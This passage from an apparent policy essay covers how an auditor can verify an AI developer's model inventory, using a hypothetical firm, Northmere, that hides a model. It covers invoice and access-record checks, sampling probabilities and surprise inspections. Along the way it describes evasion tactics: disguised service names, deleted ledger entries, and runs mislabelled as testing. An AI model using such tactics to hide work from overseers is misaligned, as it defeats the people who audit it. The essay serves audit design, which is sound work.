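The auditor can also compare the list with records the company keeps for other reasons. Northmere rents clusters A and B, so its cloud supplier sends invoices for the chips Northmere uses. The auditor could ask the supplier directly to confirm the amounts, much as a financial auditor writes to debtors. If the invoices showed a fourth cluster, Northmere would have to explain it.

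Cluster C is harder to check because Northmere owns it and pays no rent. Its electricity bills would show roughly how much it had been used, but not for what. Access records might be more useful, since 140 people have to log in to use Osprey. If those records showed heavy use of a service that matched nothing in the inventory, the auditor would have found the model. Staff could disguise the service by giving it a dull name, so the auditor should look at how much people use each service as well as its name.

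### Random sampling

Suppose Northmere's ledger for the quarter contains 100 compute allocations, which are blocks of chip time assigned to projects. Five belong to training runs that Northmere left off the list. The auditor picks 20 allocations at random and traces each to its job logs and the model it produced.

There are C(100,20) ways to choose 20 allocations from 100, and C(95,20) of them avoid all five undeclared ones. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore:

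1 − C(95,20)/C(100,20) = 1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to trace 45 allocations. The number of undeclared allocations makes a large difference:

| Allocations traced | 1 undeclared | 5 undeclared | 10 undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 30 | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |

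Sampling is good at catching frequent omissions, but not a single one. To have a 95% chance of finding one undeclared allocation, the auditor would have to trace 95% of all allocations. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, so the auditor should trace all the largest allocations first and then sample the rest.

The calculation holds only if the ledger is complete. If Northmere had deleted three of the five undeclared allocations, the ledger would list 97 allocations, and tracing 20 of them would catch at least one of the two left only 37% of the time. If it had deleted all five, the chance would be zero however many the auditor traced. The auditor should therefore first check that the ledger's total roughly agrees with the bills.

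The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises an undeclared run when it traces one. If the developer logs the run as routine testing and this fools the auditor half the time, the chance of detection with the full ledger falls from 68% to about 41%.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach used a similar method when they sampled 100 messages from a separate record and looked for the matching transcripts. Sampling is therefore already practical when a second record exists, but it needs continued funding. In 1994, according to Shen and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Even so, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling.

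### Unannounced visits and what is feasible now

An auditor who arrives without warning can count the chips in a cluster, interview staff before they have prepared, and copy logs before anyone edits them. Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only at their highest assurance level, a level they did not consider feasible in 2026. But the visits need no new technology, and a developer that trusted the auditor's security arrangements could agree to one in its next contract.

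| Check | Feasible at the end of 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the list with bills and access records | Yes, if the contract or the law gives the auditor those records | A cluster the company owns produces no rental bill |
| Randomly sampling allocations or logs | Yes | Depends on a complete ledger |
| Visiting without warning | Yes, for counting chips and interviewing staff | Can't rule out a hidden copy of a model |
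| Full compute accounting | Not reliably | Needs trustworthy measurements from every cluster |

The second row is somewhat more optimistic than the warning from Brundage and colleagues that an auditor with samples of logs and compute records would still miss undisclosed training runs. The warning makes sense if the developer chooses the samples or controls the only ledger. An auditor should do better if it checks the total against outside bills and then draws its own sample.

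### Whether a false list is still worth having

A developer determined to lie could get past most of these checks. Northmere could leave out Osprey and cluster C, sign the statement and delete the ledger entries. If the deletions went unnoticed and nobody talked, the list would only give the auditor false confidence.

Without a required inventory, Northmere could have hidden Osprey by not mentioning it. With one, it would have to tell a specific lie, which an electricity bill, an access record or any of 140 researchers could contradict, perhaps years later. A regulator would also find it much easier to prove that a signed inventory was false than that a company should have volunteered something nobody had asked for. Some companies would lie anyway, but others that would have been willing to keep quiet probably wouldn't lie.

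Food producers had to put accurate figures on their labels, but many gave wrong ones, and shoppers presumably assumed that somebody was checking. An unchecked list of models could likewise be worse than no list if the auditor examined only the listed models and readers took the list as verified. The auditor should therefore say in its report which entries it checked and which it took on trust. Northmere's auditor, for example, could write that it had checked the use of clusters A and B against the cloud supplier's invoices, but had only the company's word for cluster C.
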